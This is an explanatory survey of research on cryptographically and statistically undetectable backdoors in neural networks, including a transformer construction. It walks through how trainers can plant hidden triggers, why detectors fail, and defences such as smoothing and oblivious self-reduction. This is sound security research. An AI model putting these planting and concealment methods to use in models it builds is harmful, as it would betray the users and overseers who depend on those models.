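In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves loans. The company can later sell applicants a tiny change to their applications, such as different final digits in the requested amount. The change adds a valid signature, which gets the loan approved. The bank can't forge a signature and is extremely unlikely to find one by chance, so no feasible number of queries will reveal a difference from the original model. Even someone who has seen many altered applications can't produce a new one.

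This construction works for any model and assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) applies the idea to image classification. However, someone who reads the weights may well find the signature check, because the construction is not designed to hide it.

Fine-tuning may not remove a trojan. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any network as three copies that vote on the output. Changing one weight can change at most one vote, so the output stays the same, every gradient is zero and gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged. The proof uses units that output only 0 or 1, and a user who tried to fine-tune such a network would notice that the weights did not change.

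### Tampering only with the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues also hid a trojan from a defender who can read all the weights, in a type of model called random Fourier features. It has one hidden layer and chooses between two classes:

h(x) = the sign of Σ wᵢ × cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)), summing over the hidden units

The trainer draws each list of numbers gᵢ from a normal distribution and each bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1. Training then sets only the output weights wᵢ.

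A malicious trainer picks a secret key k and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is almost exactly a half-integer, such as 0.5 or 3.5. Adding k to an input then reverses the sign of every cosine. For example, if gᵢ·x + bᵢ is 0.1, the cosine is 0.81. If gᵢ·k is 3.5, adding k raises the 0.1 to 3.6, and the cosine becomes −0.81. The weighted sum of the cosines therefore also changes sign, and the model gives the opposite answer, except perhaps for inputs very close to the boundary between the classes.

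The lists gᵢ fall into thin, evenly spaced layers along the direction of k, so cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". The layers are obvious to anyone who knows that direction, but without it, telling the pancakes from an ordinary normal distribution is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), such as estimating the shortest distance between two points. An efficient detector for this trojan would therefore give an efficient quantum algorithm for those problems, and cryptographers believe none exists.

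The malicious trainer runs the agreed program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. As Goldwasser and colleagues point out, a cryptographic proof that the trainer ran the agreed program would not reveal the tampering unless it also covered where the random numbers came from.

The result applies only to networks with one hidden layer of random weights that training never changes. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction, with the same restriction, for random ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs. This second construction relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a slight excess of variation along a hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates. They call their work a proof of concept and leave open whether such a trojan could survive further training. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can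 also steal the key, k, by subtracting one from the other.

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) builds the cosine version with two standard Python libraries, so an attacker doesn't need special cryptographic software. The paper's statistical tests found no difference between clean and trojaned models. The theory predicts this result, but a handful of tests can't confirm that every efficient test would fail to tell the models apart.

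*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) proves that backdoors can be undetectable in deeper networks, assuming that the honest trainer also obfuscates the finished model, rewriting it so that it works as before but is unreadable. An unreadable model is then no reason for suspicion, and the attacker can hide a signature check inside it. The obfuscation this requires is far too inefficient for practical use, and ordinary developers don't obfuscate their models in this way.

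### Statistical undetectability in deep networks

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) proves that one kind of trojan can escape even a detector with unlimited computing power. The proof applies to networks that can have many layers but must meet three constraints.

1. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix A of normally distributed random numbers, which turns n inputs into a smaller number of outputs, m. Training never changes A.
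2. The rest of the network, g, roughly preserves distances. For any two inputs u and v to g, α‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖g(u) − g(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖, where α and β are positive constants.
3. The network's inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The malicious trainer first picks a trigger z, a random list of n values, each +1 or −1. The trainer then draws each row of A so that its product with z is almost zero. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az, the first layer gives almost the same output for x + z as for x. The second constraint keeps the difference small through the remaining layers.

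Suppose a row contains only the numbers 0.9, −0.4, 1.1 and 0.6, and z is (+1, +1, −1, +1). Their dot product is 0.9 − 0.4 − 1.1 + 0.6 = 0, so the inputs (100, 50, 200, 30) and (101, 51, 199, 31), which differ by z, both give 308. Someone who has only the row can find these signs by trying all 16 combinations. But the number of combinations doubles with each extra number in the row, and the same signs have to work for every row.

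A random matrix generated honestly will usually have a list of signs that works about as well, because there are 2ⁿ possible lists. The malicious trainer's matrix is unusual mainly in that someone knows a list that works. The trainer's method slightly favours matrices with more working lists, so the main technical step in the proof is to show that their number varies too little between matrices to reveal the trojan.

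The main theorem states that anyone can modify any efficient training procedure within the constraints to plant this trojan. Ignoring constants and logarithms,

total variation distance ≈ √(m/n)

strength ≥ 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × β/α)

Strength is the smallest gap between two outputs that an outsider can efficiently achieve, divided by the largest gap that the trainer's trigger leaves. A value above 1 means that the trainer can bring the outputs closer together than an outsider efficiently can.

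With m = 100 and n = 1,000,000, the distance is √0.0001, or 0.01, so no test of the weights does much better than guessing. Including the logarithm would raise the figure to about 0.03, and the unknown constants could change it further.

The trojan does leave a trace. Bogdanov and colleagues show that an efficient test, which adds up the squares of all the numbers in A, gains an advantage on the order of √(m/n). In this example, the sum averages 100,000,000 for an honest matrix and about 99,999,900 for a trojaned one. But the sum normally varies by about 14,000 between matrices, so a shortfall of 100 is almost no evidence of a trojan.

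Because n/m is 10,000 here, the strength formula gives an enormous number that no ordinary model could achieve. The theorem assumes weights have as many digits as the calculation needs, but standard 32-bit numbers have about seven, so rounding would limit how closely each row can cancel the trigger.

### What this trojan can and cannot do

Most trojans make a model give an answer the attacker has chosen, but this one makes it respond almost identically to a picture and a copy in which the trigger has altered every number. An attacker can't use it to make the model call a car a bird. The attacker also can't make two unrelated pictures match, because the second picture is always the first plus z or a small multiple of z. The clearest risk is to systems that compare inputs, which could treat a substantially altered picture as the same as the original. Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest a benign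 use, in which a trainer reveals z to prove who made the model.

The researchers demonstrated the trojan on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 small grey pictures of clothing. The network turned each picture into a feature vector. Its frozen first layer reduced the picture's 784 pixels to 256 numbers. A simple classifier trained on the feature vectors reached about 89% accuracy, or 86.5% after they made the pictures greyer to leave room for a larger trigger. Adding the trigger to a picture of an ankle boot changed the feature vector much less than switching to a picture of another boot did.

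The theorem guarantees very little at this size. With m = 256 and n = 784, √(m/n) is 0.57, which would allow a very useful detector. The strength formula gives less than 1, even with β/α at its lowest possible value. Bogdanov and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and leave the exact distance for future work.

In a second experiment, they measured how hard it is for an outsider to match the trainer, using a single layer with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs. The planted z produced an output 200 to 400 million times smaller than the best result from three search algorithms. However, they made the cancellation so exact that an honest matrix would be unlikely to have an equally good list of signs. A detector with unlimited computing power could use that difference, so the proof of statistical undetectability doesn't cover this version. They think it's plausible that efficient detectors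 would still fail.

Bogdanov and colleagues also criticise the 2022 random-features construction, whose strength they put below 1. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with pointing out that someone without the key can efficiently find better adversarial examples than the key provides. The trojan is less of a threat as a result, though still undetectable. Any such method that works on the trojaned models must also work on honest ones, or it would serve as a detector. The honest models were therefore already vulnerable to anyone who used that method.

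### How far the proof reaches

| Constraint | Meets it | Does not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen random first layer | Random-feature models; models that begin with a random projection | Standard image networks and language models, which train their first layer |
| Later layers preserve distances | Networks with "leaky" ReLU units and no later compression | Ordinary ReLU networks; classifiers that reduce many features to ten scores |
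| Whole-number inputs | Digital images, text | Unrounded measurements |

ResNet-18, which many trojan experiments use, doesn't meet the first two constraints. Bogdanov and colleagues used feature vectors in their demonstration because a ten-class output would have violated the second constraint. Text meets the third constraint, but changing every token's number by 1 would turn a sentence into nonsense. A network that doesn't meet the constraints may still have an undetectable trojan, but this theorem doesn't show that it can.

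The proofs depend on the hardness of lattice problems in different ways. An efficient lattice algorithm could expose the trojan in the 2022 random-features construction. Bogdanov and colleagues prove statistical undetectability without assuming that lattice problems are hard. They use that assumption only to show that outsiders can't find matching pairs of their own. A fast lattice algorithm might let anyone find such pairs, as the trainer can, but it still wouldn't reveal which models a trainer had tampered with.

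Nobody has proved that these lattice problems are hard. Cryptographers trust them because researchers have tried for years to solve them efficiently and failed, including while examining them as a basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a polynomial-time algorithm for them, and Collins and colleagues still relied on their hardness in September. A faster algorithm that still took more than polynomial time would weaken the protection at any given size, but the theorems would still hold.

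### Attempts on practical image classifiers

Two papers from May 2026 tried to bring undetectability to networks people do use. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, start with a trained classifier and alter only its last, fully connected layers. They choose a secret direction s with few nonzero entries and optimise a faint trigger that pushes an image's features along it. They then change some of the columns of weights from w to

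w + η + ξ × s

where η is random noise spread over the whole column and ξ is a random number that sets the strength of the trojan's signal. Later layers pass the signal on to the attacker's chosen class. On CIFAR-10, attack success was 99.5% for a small convolutional network, 93.5% for ResNet-18 and 99.6% for a vision transformer. Three trigger-inversion detectors, including Neural Cleanse, had an average advantage of 0.12 across nine combinations of network and dataset.

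The proof compares the trojaned model with a reference model that has the noise η but no signal. Telling them apart is at least as hard as sparse PCA. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that the reference is not a naturally occurring model. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter because, if the noise is small enough, the reference produces the same outputs as the original, so a sound detector would have to classify it as clean.

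That reply shows that no efficient detector can be right about every possible model. A defender needs a detector to be right only about the models people distribute. Honest developers don't normally add this noise, so rejecting every model that appears to contain it might catch the trojan with few false alarms. If the original model is public, comparing the weights would reveal the change.

The experiments also fit the theory poorly. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. If the noise caused the drop, the reference doesn't meet the proof's requirement that it behave like the original. If the signal caused it, a defender who knew the original accuracy could tell the trojaned model from the reference by measuring accuracy. The theorem describes what happens as layers grow wider, so it doesn't rule out detection at the sizes tested.

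Eggen and colleagues amplify a direction that the network has already learned. They train a simple classifier to separate the internal activations of two classes, such as cars and birds, and keep the largest entries of the direction that divides them. They add a layer, stretch its weights along that direction, and merge it into the output layer so that the network's design looks unchanged. They then optimise a trigger that pushes images of cars across the boundary. The attack worked on ResNet-18 and a vision transformer with little loss of accuracy, and none of five defences stopped it without ruining the model.

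This trojan is only conjectured to be undetectable. A detector would have to distinguish two distributions of trained weights that nobody knows how to describe. This makes it difficult to prove either that the trojan can be detected or that it can't, but it isn't evidence that detection is hard.

For language models, Eggen and colleagues describe a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that builds cryptographic functions into a transformer. No efficient search can find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour, even with access to the weights. But the construction doesn't fully hide that someone has altered the model.

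### Defending without detecting

Users can defend against both of the trojans that hide in a frozen random layer simply by drawing the random numbers themselves. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest this for outsourced training in general. It is especially easy when training never changes the layer, because the user can check that the returned model still contains the same numbers. It doesn't help someone who downloads a finished model.

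They also analyse smoothing, in which the user adds random noise to an input many times and averages the model's answers. If the noise is much larger than the trigger, the average is nearly the same with or without the trigger, however the attacker built the model. But more noise makes the answers less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger. Smoothing brings the outputs for similar inputs closer together, so it also wouldn't help against the trojan of Bogdanov and colleagues, whose outputs for similar inputs are already too close.

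Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that a user can sometimes weaken or remove a trojan without detecting it or seeing the weights. Their methods draw on an idea called random self-reducibility, in which the answer to one question follows from the answers to random ones. Suppose the correct answers follow a linear rule f that nobody knows, and the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, including every input with a trigger. To get the answer for a suspicious input x, the user picks a random r, queries the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts:

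f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

If the arithmetic wraps around like a clock, each query on its own is a completely random input, so both answers are correct at least 98% of the time, whatever trigger x contains. Repeating this with new values of r and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

The method needs a known relationship between the correct answers to different inputs. The label of one photograph can't be worked out from the labels of others, so the result doesn't carry over directly to image classifiers.

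*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano et al., 2024) studies the conditions under which a defender can recognise a trigger as it arrives. In the paper's game, an attacker changes a function's output on one input, the trigger, and leaves it the same on almost all others. The defender must then decide whether a given input is the trigger. The attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. This excludes the signature trojan, because its triggers must contain valid signatures.

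If neither side has computational limits, defence is exactly as hard as learning. A defender who can learn the function from its outputs on other inputs can predict its output on the suspicious input and compare the prediction with the actual output. With computational limits, defence is strictly easier than learning, but it is impossible for classes of functions that include obfuscated programs. Large neural networks can compute such programs, so no defence of this kind works for all of them. The result leaves open whether a defence could work for the much narrower set of networks that ordinary training produces.
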